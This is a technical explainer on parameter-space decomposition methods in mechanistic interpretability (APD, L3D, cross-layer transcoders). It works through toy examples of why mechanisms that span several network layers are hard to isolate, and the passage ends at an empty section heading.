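# Isolating neural network mechanisms that span several layers by decomposing the parameters

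## Mechanisms, layers and parameter space

Parameter-space decomposition is a family of methods for finding out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on the numbers it learned in training, called its parameters or weights. The methods split these weights into a sum of simpler parts, chosen so that only a few parts matter on any one input. Since a part can include weights from every layer, the methods might isolate computations that are spread across several layers.

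Parameter decomposition has three main versions so far. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) proposed a successor, SPD, that needs less compute. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used a third method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to decompose a small language model.

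### Layers and the stream between them

A weight matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector (a list of numbers) into another. Each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers. Two matrices in a row have the same effect as one combined matrix, so networks place a nonlinear function between them. The simplest is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one of the numbers that such a function acts on. A layer is a block of matrices and nonlinear functions, and deep networks stack many layers.

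Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keep one vector for each token. Each layer has two sublayers, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention sublayer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how much attention to give each earlier token, then copies information from those tokens to the later one. The MLP processes each token separately, using one matrix to map its vector to a larger number of neurons and a second to map the result back to the original width. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is small but has a standard layout. It has four layers, token vectors of 768 numbers, and 3,072 neurons and six attention heads per layer. About 28 million of its 67 million parameters are in 24 matrices, with four for attention and two for the MLP in each layer.

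Researchers call the running vector for a token the residual stream. A sublayer does not replace this vector; it reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back. Leaving attention aside, two layers with MLPs $m_1$ and $m_2$ turn a starting vector $x$ into

$$x + m_1(x) + m_2\big(x + m_1(x)\big).$$

Suppose that for some computation $m_2$ reads only directions of the stream to which $m_1$ has written nothing. The last term is then $m_2(x)$, and the two MLPs act like a single MLP with twice as many neurons. How the neurons are divided between the two layers doesn't affect the result. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, describe such layers as "almost parallel branches", and think the arrangement might be quite natural in a model with more layers than the computation has steps. Layers can also share work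 in sequence, when the first writes an intermediate result and the second reads it. In both cases the relevant weights are spread across the two layers, so inspecting one layer shows only part of the mechanism.

### Mechanisms, and why neurons do not reveal them

Bushnaq and colleagues use the word *mechanism* loosely, for whatever a network uses to get from input to output. Their one firm assumption is that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input. For instance, the mechanism a language model uses to close an open bracket should be inactive on text without brackets. If the whole network worked equally on every input, it would have no separable parts to find. A *cross-layer mechanism* is one whose weights lie in more than one layer.

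A real network may not have one correct division into mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the idea that it does an unexamined assumption, and points out that biologists study mechanisms nested within mechanisms without any one level being the right one. Lee Sharkey, a co-author of the APD and VPD papers, told Filan in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that he had not made up his mind whether a decomposition uncovers something that is really there or is only the shortest explanation anyone can find.

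Not every neuron is one mechanism. One reason is *superposition*, in which networks store or compute more things than they have dimensions or neurons, with some interference between them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which two features, each either 0 or 1, are stored as a single number, their difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. ReLU($h$) returns the first feature and ReLU($-h$) the second. Both are correct unless both features are on, when $h$ is 0 and both appear absent. If each feature is independently on one time in a hundred, this happens on one input in ten thousand. The method depends on the ReLU as well as on the features being rare, because no linear readout recovers more than half the variance of either feature, however rarely they occur.

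The *rank* of a matrix measures how many separate things it does to its input. A rank-one matrix reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2) reads the direction (3, 0, 1) and writes the direction (1, 2). For the input (1, 5, 2), it computes 3·1 + 0·5 + 1·2 = 5 and returns 5·(1, 2) = (5, 10). Every other input also yields a multiple of (1, 2). Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number of them needed.

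*Ablation* means fully or partly removing a component of a network to see whether the output changes. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that respond to French text. Ablating one such neuron raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. A neuron can therefore be a good detector of French even if the model doesn't depend on it very much.

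### One vector for all the weights

As Sharkey explained to Filan, a whole network can be written as a single vector in parameter space, with one entry per weight, by flattening every matrix into a list and joining the lists end to end. A toy network with two layers and one 2×2 matrix in each has an eight-dimensional parameter space. The vector (0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0) is a direction in that space with one nonzero entry in each layer. Mathematically, it is as ordinary as a direction that stays inside one layer.

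A *parameter component* is a vector in parameter space proposed as one mechanism. It is more flexible than a subset of the weights because two mechanisms can each contribute part of the same weight's value. If a weight equals 5, for example, one component may contribute 3 and another 2.

Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue using only one mechanism, made up of several neurons spread over several layers. They argue that a single vector in parameter space still implements this mechanism. On inputs where the network uses the fact, changing the weights along that vector changes the output. On all other inputs, ablating the weights along that vector to zero should leave the output unchanged. The example is hypothetical and not backed by measurements, but it describes what a successful decomposition would have to achieve.

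They look for mechanisms in parameter space because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts the whole parameter vector step by step, so any mechanisms it builds must be in that vector. The space also includes the full vector, which does everything the network does, and the zero vector, which does nothing. Vectors in this space can cross the boundaries between neurons, heads and layers. But there are infinitely many ways to write one vector as a sum of others, most of them useless, so finding a useful decomposition depends heavily on the conditions one imposes on the parts.

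### Methods that decompose activations

Most earlier work decomposes a network's activations, the numbers it computes on a particular input, rather than its weights, which stay fixed after training. In the main tools, an encoder turns activations into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder turns that list into an approximation of some target. Researchers call each entry in the list a latent or a feature, and hope that it stands for one recognisable concept. The tools differ in which activations the encoder takes as input and which target the decoder approximates.

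| Tool | Takes in | Returns an approximation of |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | activations at one place in the network | those same activations |
| Transcoder | the input to one MLP | that MLP's output |
| Crosscoder (basic form) | activations at several layers together | the activations at all those layers |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the residual stream, read at one layer by each latent | the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one |

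A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer represents but not how the network computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda built transcoders to address this. Autoencoder features typically combine many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing a computation through them becomes unmanageable. A transcoder replaces the original MLP with a wider one that has few active neurons and connections that are easier to follow.

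Both tools still handle each layer separately. Lindsey and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which two features combine into a third over two layers, and all three then persist in the stream. Separate autoencoders would list 13 features there. An ideal crosscoder would list three. Its latents sum contributions from every layer before the threshold,

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W^{l}_{enc}\, a^{l}(x) + b_{enc}\Big),$$

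where $a^l(x)$ stands for the activations at layer $l$, and a separate decoder for each layer turns $f(x)$ back into that layer's activations.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the cross-layer transcoder in order to trace whole computations. The approximation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up what the latents of that layer and all earlier ones write there:

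$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of latents that read the stream at layer $\ell'$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the team replaced all the MLPs of a relatively small 18-layer model with the largest version of their tool. The most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones. Paths from input to output averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. The tool does not cover attention, so it cannot be used to explain why a head attends where it does.

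Cross-layer transcoders have also been applied outside language models. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* applies them to a protein model, on the grounds that methods that work layer by layer miss computation between layers. In an image model, however, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that cross-layer and ordinary transcoders had very similar accuracy, and that both degraded when they replaced every layer for all tokens.

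### How far representations spread in real networks

Braun and colleagues trace the suspicion that networks spread representations across neurons to work by Hinton in 1981, and the same suspicion about attention heads and layers to papers from the 2020s. In 2021 Yun and colleagues fitted one dictionary of features to all layers of a transformer. Lindsey and colleagues believe this was the first work to follow learned features from layer to layer in this way.

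Lindsey's team trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model. Most features peaked at one layer, often fading gradually on either side, and many kept substantial decoder weights across most or all layers. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder also reached a lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders, so the layers hold a good deal of redundant structure. Neither result shows whether several layers compute a feature together, because, as the team points out, one layer could produce a feature and the next merely amplify it.

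Decoder weights can also be a misleading measure of how widely a latent is spread across layers. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas et al., 2026) trained crosscoders on eight locations in each of four language models and scored the spread of each latent in two ways, from 1 (everything at one layer) to 8 (an even spread). The average score was above 7 when based on decoder weights, but about 2 when based on how much a latent's activation changed as each layer was blanked out in turn at the crosscoder's input. The paper's own crosscoder variant roughly doubled the second score and cut reconstruction error by 25–50%. The better reconstruction suggests that the shared structure is real, but the doubled score is weak evidence for it because the variant's training penalises latents that rely on a single layer.

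For attention heads the evidence is more direct. Bushnaq and colleagues studied one layer of their four-layer model, where one head attends mostly to the previous token and others do so to a lesser degree. They found a rank-one piece of the query matrix and one of the key matrix (heads compare queries with keys to determine where to attend), each with substantial weight in several heads. Ablating the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing the two pieces' interaction from the attention scores destroyed that attention in every head where it had been at least moderately strong. This shows a computation spread over heads within one layer, but does not demonstrate one spread over several layers.

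### From activations back to weights

Even a perfect account of a network's activations would not determine its weights. If a neuron has two inputs that are equal on all the data, weights of (2, 0) and (1, 1) produce identical activations. They would produce different activations if the two inputs differed from each other.

Transcoders add another difficulty because the connections they expose are in their own weights, not the network's. Ameisen and colleagues note that a cross-layer transcoder with zero error on its training data might still have learned a different function from the network's. On a prompt pairing Zagreb with Croatia and Copenhagen with a blank, ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other across successive layers. The cross-layer transcoder combined the repeated Copenhagen features into layer 1, so it no longer showed this interaction.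 More generally, when the team perturbed the model and its transcoder-based replacement in the same way, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged badly in subsequent layers.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the failure in a network with hand-set weights. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Its first layer computes the two XORs and its second combines them. The longer write-up of the experiment reports that a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced every output without activating any second-layer latents. It used eight first-layer latents as a lookup table, even though ablating the one neuron in the network's real second layer destroys the answer.

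The training penalty does little to discourage this shortcut. It applies to the length of a latent's decoder vectors joined into one, and four equal vectors joined together are only twice as long as one, so a latent that writes to four layers incurs at most twice the penalty of a latent that writes to one. Some readers of the write-up were unpersuaded, including one who cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, which the toy experiment had not tested. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder's first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while transcoders confined to single layers showed no such difference. This suggests that the shortcut also occurs in real models, but the evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2 small.

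Parameter decomposition avoids the stand-in. As Bushnaq and colleagues note, every combination of parameter components is a possible set of weights for the original architecture, so one can load it into the network and run it.

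## What a decomposition must achieve, and the first algorithm

Braun and colleagues take their conditions on the parts from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of data is the shortest one. Describing a network neuron by neuron is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and many neurons take part in several unrelated computations. A good decomposition should allow a much shorter description of what the network did on each input.

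### The conditions

Write $\theta^*$ for the weights of the *target model*, the trained network that one wants to decompose, and $P_1, \dots, P_C$ for the parameter components. The components must add up to the weights:

$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c.$$

Bushnaq and colleagues call this property *parameter-faithfulness*. It is stricter than matching the network's behaviour, because different sets of weights can compute the same function.

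The network should also need only a few components on any one input, and each component should be simple. These two requirements conflict. Sharkey pointed out to Filan that a decomposition whose only component is the whole network has the right sum and uses one component per input, but breaks nothing down. If each weight were its own component, the components would be very simple, but the network would need huge numbers of them on each input.

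"Simple" here means low rank. Braun and colleagues add up the ranks of a component's matrices over all layers, so a component that reads and writes one direction in each of two layers has a total rank of two. Sharkey told Filan that the team was not fully happy with this measure, partly because it still treats layers as special.

The sum condition guards against a known problem with transcoders. If a layer just applies a linear map, a larger transcoder can always find more features, each active on fewer inputs, even though the layer does only one thing. Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional vector, and its inputs point in three directions at 120° to each other. A transcoder can give each direction its own latent, because the ReLU sets that latent to zero on the other two. Matrices that sum to the layer's weights cannot separate the directions this way, because unit vectors along the three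 directions sum to zero. A matrix that copied the first and ignored the others would have to map zero to a nonzero vector, which is impossible. Braun and colleagues argue that the best decomposition of such a layer is therefore one component that performs the whole map, however many components are available.

One reader of the paper asked whether a mixture-of-experts model, in which a gate sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, is already a crude parameter decomposition. Its experts add up to the network and only a few are active at once, though nothing requires each expert to be simple. The authors partly agreed, but noted that a single expert at least has lower rank than the whole model.

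### Removing unneeded parts in any combination

The conditions so far leave a loophole. Suppose someone trains a separate network of the same shape for every task the target model can do, or even for every input, and ignores how the target model works. Call these networks $P_1, \dots, P_{C-1}$, and let one more component hold whatever is missing:

$$P_C = \theta^* - \sum_{c=1}^{C-1} P_c.$$

The components now add up exactly to the target model, and on every input one of them is enough to produce the right output. But the decomposition is only a lookup table, and its parts may have nothing to do with the target model's mechanisms. Requiring the components to be simple does not help much, because the penalty applies only to components in use, and the last component, however complicated, is never used.

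A network with two weights shows what has gone wrong. It computes $2x_1 + 3x_2$, and its only inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sensible decomposition is (2, 0) + (0, 3). A spurious one is

$$(2, 50) + (-40, 3) + (40, -50) = (2, 3).$$

On the input (1, 0) the first component alone gives 2, which is correct, and on (0, 1) the second alone gives 3. But removing only the second component on (1, 0) changes the output from 2 to 42, because the second and third components were cancelling each other on that input. Shrinking both by the same fraction would not reveal this, since they would still cancel, so the test has to include removing one without the other.

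Braun and colleagues therefore require that one can remove the unneeded components partly or wholly, in any combination, without changing the output. Let $s_c(x)$ be 1 if the network needs component $c$ on input $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$f\Big(x \;\Big|\; \sum_{c} m_c P_c\Big) \approx f(x \mid \theta^*) \quad \text{for every choice of } m_c \text{ between } s_c(x) \text{ and } 1.$$

Bushnaq and colleagues call this property *mechanistic faithfulness*. In the sensible decomposition above, removing any fraction of (0, 3) when the input is (1, 0) leaves the output at 2.

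The condition also addresses an objection about how to decide which components an input needs. A reader suspected that using a trained function to choose them could produce mechanisms that the model doesn't have, as can happen in other work on circuits. The authors replied that the function can be as flexible as one likes, because if the output must stay the same under every partial removal, the choice of components cannot do any useful computation of its own. They considered this one of the biggest conceptual differences between APD and transcoders or crosscoders.

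The strength of that reply depends on how thoroughly the condition is checked, and nobody can check every combination. With 100 unneeded components, there are about $10^{30}$ ways to remove some and keep the others whole, even before counting partial removals, so every practical method has to approximate the condition.

### The cost of describing one input

The requirements for few components and simple components both come from a single calculation. Suppose we record, for each input, which components affected the output and how strongly, using $\alpha$ bits for each strength. Listing a strength for all $C$ components takes $C\alpha$ bits. If most strengths are zero, listing only the active components takes fewer bits. Each active component needs $\log_2 C$ bits for its index and $\alpha$ bits for its strength. With 1,024 components and $\alpha = 8$, the full list takes 8,192 bits, while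 a list of five active components takes 5 × (10 + 8) = 90 bits.

This assumes that every component is a rank-one matrix in one layer. Braun and colleagues treat a larger component as a bundle of rank-one pieces that share an index but keep their own strengths. The cost of describing input $x$ is then

$$L(x) = \sum_{c \text{ active on } x} \Big( \log_2 C + \alpha \sum_{l} \text{rank}(P_{c,l}) \Big),$$

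where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in matrix $l$.

Take two rank-one pieces in different layers, with the same numbers as before. As separate components they cost 36 bits on an input that needs both, and as one component they cost 26. But on an input that needs only one of them, the merged component still costs 26 bits instead of 18. Merging therefore saves $\log_2 C$ bits whenever the network needs both pieces and wastes $\alpha$ bits whenever it needs only one. It pays if

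$$\alpha \cdot \Pr(\text{exactly one needed}) < \log_2 C \cdot \Pr(\text{both needed}).$$

This inequality gives the same condition for merging two pieces whether they are in the same matrix or in different layers, so minimising the cost can produce a cross-layer mechanism without anyone specifying the layers in advance.

The value of $\alpha$ sets how finely the method divides the network. At $\alpha = 0$, rank is not penalized, and the optimal decomposition is a single component containing the entire target model. As $\alpha$ grows, pieces have to occur together more reliably before it is better to merge them, and Braun and colleagues conclude that in the limit every component has rank one. At any finite $\alpha$, though, it is still better to merge two pieces that the network never needs separately.

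The result therefore depends on the inputs. Filan asked whether APD applied to a car would put the speedometer and the steering wheel in one component, since both are in use whenever the car is moving. Sharkey agreed that separating two mechanisms requires inputs on which one is active and the other is not. He also accepted that for some networks such inputs may not exist. In a network trained only to multiply elements of a mathematical group, every mechanism might be active on every input. APD would then return the original network, an outcome Sharkey said he was willing to accept.

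Filan also asked why the method minimises the number of components per input and not the total number. Suppose one input uses components 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6, when three shared components would do for both. The formula barely penalises this, since doubling $C$ adds only one bit per active component. Sharkey replied that the method also aims for few components overall, and that training should favour sharing because it averages over many inputs. Filan took this to mean that the argument works only if the network reuses the same parts, so that training pulls both sets of components towards them, which Sharkey thought was roughly right.

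A reader raised a more technical objection to the rank term, arguing that if a component has one overall strength, $\alpha$ bits should be enough to record it whatever the component's rank. The calculation would then justify using few components, but not making them simple. The authors replied that they meant to record each rank-one piece separately, but conceded that they couldn't yet explain why anyone receiving the description would want those separate numbers, and that this part of the mathematics was still unsatisfying. Low rank may still be a reasonable measure of simplicity, but the derivation supports it less firmly than it appears to.

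### The assumption of parameter linearity

Any method of this kind can succeed only if, at least approximately, the network has mechanisms that add up to its weights and the unused ones can be removed without changing its output. Braun and colleagues call this the *assumption of parameter linearity*. The output can still be a nonlinear function of the weights.

The main support is theoretical. Mathematical constructions that pack many small circuits into one network in superposition do so by adding the circuits in parameter space. According to Braun and colleagues, these constructions meet the removal condition up to an error about as large as the noise that superposition already causes in the outputs. The toy networks on which they tried APD also passed a rough check with random combinations of components. A reader suggested further evidence from task arithmetic, in which researchers edit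 models by adding and subtracting differences between sets of weights. Braun and colleagues said that observations from several areas had encouraged them to expect linearity, but that such work compares similar models and does not decompose one.

A network whose idle mechanisms cannot be removed harmlessly would count against the assumption. For instance, the rest of the network might have learned to compensate for interference from idle mechanisms. Removing them would then disturb the output, and nearly every component would count as needed on nearly every input. One failed decomposition would not establish this, since the optimiser might have missed a better one. Stronger evidence would be a network with known mechanisms whose weights fail the removal test directly, or repeated failure by methods that succeed elsewhere. Braun and colleagues regard the question as empirical for networks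 beyond toy size.

### How APD works

APD begins with $C$ randomly initialised components, each with a full set of weight matrices for the network. It treats the biases, constants that a network adds after multiplying by a matrix, as one extra component that is always active. Training reduces a loss, one part of which is the mean squared difference between the sum of the components and the target model's weights.

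For each input, APD runs the target model and computes the gradient of every output, meaning the rate at which that output changes as each weight changes. It then gives each component an *attribution*, an estimate of how much the component matters on this input:

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_{i} \frac{\partial f_o(x,\theta^*)}{\partial \theta_i}\, P_{c,i}\Big)^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of outputs and $i$ runs over all the network's weights. The inner sum estimates how much removing component $c$ would change output $o$, assuming the output changes linearly as the component shrinks. The rest of the formula averages the size of this change over the outputs.

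In the two-weight network, the gradient on the input (1, 0) is (1, 0). The sensible components (2, 0) and (0, 3) correctly get attributions of 2 and 0. The spurious components get 2, 40 and 40, so the two that cancel each other look the most important. APD uses these attributions to approximate the removal condition without trying out the combinations.

Next, APD keeps the components with the largest attributions and discards the rest. The number to keep, $k$, is an average over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more components than others. In one experiment $k$ was 1.28 and the batch held 2,048 inputs, which gave 2,621 places to share out. A second forward pass uses only the sum of the chosen components, $\kappa(x)$, and a second part of the loss measures how far its output is from the target model's:

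$$L_{\text{minimality}}(x) = D\big(f(x \mid \theta^*),\, f(x \mid \kappa(x))\big).$$

$D$ can be the mean squared error or, for a model that outputs probabilities, the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Training on this loss makes the chosen components better at producing the output by themselves. With the spurious decomposition and $k = 1$, APD would select one of the cancelling components and output −40 or 40 instead of 2, so the loss would be large.

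The chosen components can produce the correct output in a different way from the target model, so in some experiments Braun and colleagues also trained the second pass to match some of the target model's internal activations. They did not want to match all of them, because theory predicts that unused components add internal noise that a later nonlinearity filters out. They had no principled rule for how much to match.

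The last part of the loss keeps the active components simple. Gradient descent cannot minimise rank directly because rank jumps between whole numbers. APD instead uses the *singular values* of each matrix, which are the strengths of the separate rank-one pieces into which a standard factorisation splits it. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. APD replaces this count with a sum of powers, based on a quantity called the Schatten norm:

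$$L_{\text{simplicity}}(x) = \sum_{c \text{ active on } x} \; \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^{p},$$

where $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ is the $m$-th singular value of component $c$ in matrix $l$. With $p = 0.9$, singular values of 1 and 1 cost 2, while 2 and 0 cost about 1.87, so the penalty favours concentrating a component's strength in fewer directions. To avoid factorising every matrix at every step, APD stores each one as a sum of products of two vectors and uses the lengths of the vectors to stand in for the singular values.

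The total loss is the error in the sum, plus $\beta$ times the minimality loss, plus $\alpha$ times the simplicity loss. Braun and colleagues also tried a version without $k$, which penalised all attributions and so pushed most of them towards zero. It worked less well in early tests, and they did not know why.

### What APD costs

Each component takes as much memory as the target model. If the number of components grew in proportion to the number of weights, $N$, memory would grow as $N^2$. The four-layer language model described earlier has 28 million matrix weights, so this would mean storing nearly 800 trillion numbers. Braun and colleagues consider this a worst case. Theory suggests that a network with many mechanisms must keep most of them low in rank or confined to a few layers, and such components would take much less memory. They also point out that sparse autoencoders, the main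 alternative, would need training at every layer, and that the right size for them isn't known in advance.

Computing time is also a problem, because the attribution formula needs one backward pass (a run through the network in reverse to compute gradients) for every output. The main toy networks had at most 100 outputs, but a language model has one for each token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands. Braun and colleagues mention a randomised technique that might reduce the number of passes to one.

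APD is also hard to tune. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that APD recovers the known mechanisms of toy networks only within a very narrow range of settings. The weights on the losses matter most. For a toy network that stores 5 features in 2 dimensions, Braun and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 and $\alpha$ to 0.7. For the same kind of network with 40 features in 10 dimensions, they set $\beta$ to 10 and $\alpha$ to 20.

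If $k$ is too large, APD spreads one computation over several components to fill the available places, and if it is too small, APD packs two computations into one component. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes what it considers an incorrect split of one matrix in the original experiments to a badly chosen $k$. Sharkey told Filan that the team had found suitable values by searching for those that gave the known right answer, but nobody has such an answer for a real model. Filan wondered whether the description-length principle could determine $k$ instead. Sharkey thought it could help, but only after someone had chosen the acceptable error and the level of simplicity, so he expected a range of trade-offs rather than one best setting.

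The attributions are the most debatable part. They assume that the effect of removing a component is proportional to the effect of changing it slightly, and this fails badly in attention. Suppose a head's attention is split between two tokens, and a component contributes the first token's entire score of 10 while the second token scores 0. The first token gets 99.995% of the attention. Small changes in its score now have almost no effect, so extrapolating from the gradient suggests that removing the component would lower the token's share by about 0.05 percentage points, when it would actually fall to 50%. A component that fully determines where a head attends can therefore look unimportant.

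Readers disagreed about how much this matters. One reported that gradient attributions nearly matched the effects of real removals, both in transformers and in Mamba, a non-transformer language model. The authors had also tried removing components one at a time, mostly on a small hand-built network, and noticed little difference, but they expected gradients alone to be inadequate for larger models or other architectures. Readers who worried about saturated attention could show why the gradient estimate must fail there, but not how often attention saturates in modern language models.

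APD also doesn't train the discarded components to matter less on the inputs where it drops them. Filan suggested adding a step to do this, and Sharkey thought it was worth trying and didn't recall the team having done so. The second pass tests only the case where all the discarded components are removed together, and APD relies on the attributions for the rest of the removal condition.

### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

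*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) also looks for directions in the parameter space of a whole network, but it doesn't require them to add up to the weights. Its method, L3D, decomposes gradients instead. For each input, L3D uses the model's output on another, randomly chosen input as a reference. It then computes the gradient, which measures how changing each weight would move the first output towards or away from the reference. Weights that play no part in processing an input should have little or no gradient on it.

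L3D learns a set of directions, which the authors call subnetworks, such that a few of them are enough to rebuild any one of these gradients:

$$\nabla_W D \approx V^{\text{out}}\, \Lambda\, V^{\text{in}}\, \nabla_W D.$$

The matrix $V^{\text{in}}$ turns the gradient into a list of strengths, one per subnetwork. $\Lambda$ keeps the largest and sets the others to zero, and $V^{\text{out}}$ turns the result back into a gradient. This resembles a sparse autoencoder that works on gradients, but each subnetwork must also have low rank.

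In the two-weight network, the gradient is a multiple of (1, 0) on the input (1, 0) and a multiple of (0, 1) on the input (0, 1), whichever reference one uses. L3D would find those two directions, but not the values 2 and 3. It identifies which changes to the weights would affect which inputs, but doesn't divide up the weights the network already has. To test a subnetwork, one moves the weights slightly along it and checks that the outputs change on the inputs that use it and hardly change on others.

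Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four kinds of toy network. In one that compresses five features into two dimensions, L3D found one subnetwork per feature and reconstructed the gradients with 19% error, which they link to interference between features that are active together. In a network that computes weighted sums of ten inputs, where the subnetworks have to share weights, the error was 6.4%, and coefficients estimated from the subnetworks closely matched the true ones ($r^2 = 0.92$). A third network had 30 inputs that switched on and off in groups of five. L3D used six of the eight available subnetworks, one for each group.

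The fourth network is the most relevant to cross-layer mechanisms. It squares each of five inputs and has four hidden layers of ten neurons. Each subnetwork followed one input through the layers to the corresponding output. Moving the weights along a subnetwork mainly changed that output, although very large moves began to affect the others. The error was high, at 32%, which the authors attribute largely to a setting that allowed only half a subnetwork per input on average. Runs with 3, 10 and 15 subnetworks also produced subnetworks specific to one input, so the result did not depend on choosing the right number. However, the network is very small and has one obvious path per input.

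Like APD's attributions, L3D relies on gradients, so it may also miss parts of a network where small and large changes have different effects. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that gradients work as well as they do because large models have more parameters than they need. They also ask whether a decomposition should include a circuit that matters for every output and supports the more specialised ones. L3D itself looks for directions that matter on only some inputs.

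The trials of L3D on real models were brief. With 100 subnetworks, L3D left an error of 40% for one attention block of an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and 23% for one block of an image classifier. Many of the language model's subnetworks seemed to have a recognisable role, such as completing "Thank" with "you". Each trial covered a single block, so neither tested whether L3D can find mechanisms that span several blocks of a real model.

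## Why mechanisms spread over several layers are harder to isolate

Braun and colleagues tried APD on small residual networks trained to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. One network had 50 neurons in a single MLP. Another had 25 neurons in each of two MLPs and used neurons from both to compute each function. A simplified version of the second network, with one input, one neuron per layer and hand-picked weights, is enough to show why spreading a function over two layers makes it harder to isolate.

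### One function in two layers

The first layer adds 0.6 ReLU(x) to the stream. The second reads the updated stream $h$ and adds a quarter of its ReLU:

$$h = x + 0.6\,\text{ReLU}(x), \qquad y = h + 0.25\,\text{ReLU}(h).$$

If x is negative, both ReLUs return zero and y = x. If x is positive, h is 1.6x and y is 1.25 × 1.6x = 2x. The network therefore computes x + ReLU(x) exactly. At x = 1, removing one or both layers' parts has these effects:

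| Parts kept | Stream after layer 1 | Layer 2 adds | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | – |
| Layer 2 only | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Layer 1 only | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The separate drops add up to 1.15, but removing both parts lowers the output by only 1.0. The extra 0.15 is layer 2's response to what layer 1 wrote (0.25 × 0.6). Removing either part removes this response, so the sum counts it twice. If two neurons in the same layer wrote 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the separate drops would add up to 1.0.

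Removing layer 1 has an effect of 0.75 while layer 2 is in place and 0.6 once layer 2 has been removed, so layer 1 has no single effect size. Anyone who studies the layers one at a time has to decide what state to keep the other layer in.

The mismatch can also go the other way. Suppose layer 1 writes 1 to an empty stream, and layer 2 adds ReLU(1 − h), which makes up any shortfall. Removing either layer leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Each layer looks dispensable by itself, but the network needs at least one of them, and the outputs don't determine which one to call necessary. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* cites earlier work that found this kind of self-repair in language models, and concludes that a network may use a part to compute an output even if it could still produce that output without it.

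A part can also act strongly within its own layer and still not matter, because later parts may suppress its effect, as Bushnaq and colleagues note. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* raises this as a possible weakness of its method, which predicts a part's importance from activations at that part's layer and so might mark parts as needed when they aren't. The paper did not measure how often this happens.

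### What the gradient estimate gets wrong

APD's attributions assume that the output changes in proportion as a component shrinks, which is not true here. Each layer of the example has a read weight, equal to 1, and a write weight, equal to 0.6 or 0.25. Scaling the whole component by $m$ scales all four weights, so at x = 1 the component contributes

$$0.6m^2 + 0.25m^2\,(1 + 0.6m^2) = 0.85m^2 + 0.15m^4.$$

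At full strength this is 1.0, the true effect of removing the component. The slope there is 2 × 0.85 + 4 × 0.15 = 2.3, which APD would assign as the attribution. Adding up the contributions of individual weights gives the same answer, since each of layer 1's two weights contributes 0.75 and each of layer 2's contributes 0.4.

A one-layer version, with read and write weights of 1, contributes $m^2$ and has an attribution of 2.0. The estimate counts each path through the network once for every weight on it, so it counts a path through one layer twice and the path through both layers four times.

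The doubling alone is harmless because APD uses attributions only to rank components, but the further 0.3 can change the ranking. A one-layer component with a true effect of 1.1 would get an attribution of 2.2 and rank below the two-layer component, even though removing it would have a larger effect. Splitting this function across more layers increases the overestimate, but the attribution stays below 4 ln 2 (about 2.77) as long as every layer adds a positive share. This error is mild compared with the one caused by saturated attention.

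Braun and colleagues suggest integrated gradients as a possible remedy. This technique averages the slope over the path from zero to full strength, and in the example it gives exactly 1.0. But it would require gradients at several strengths for each component.

### Why a second layer costs extra

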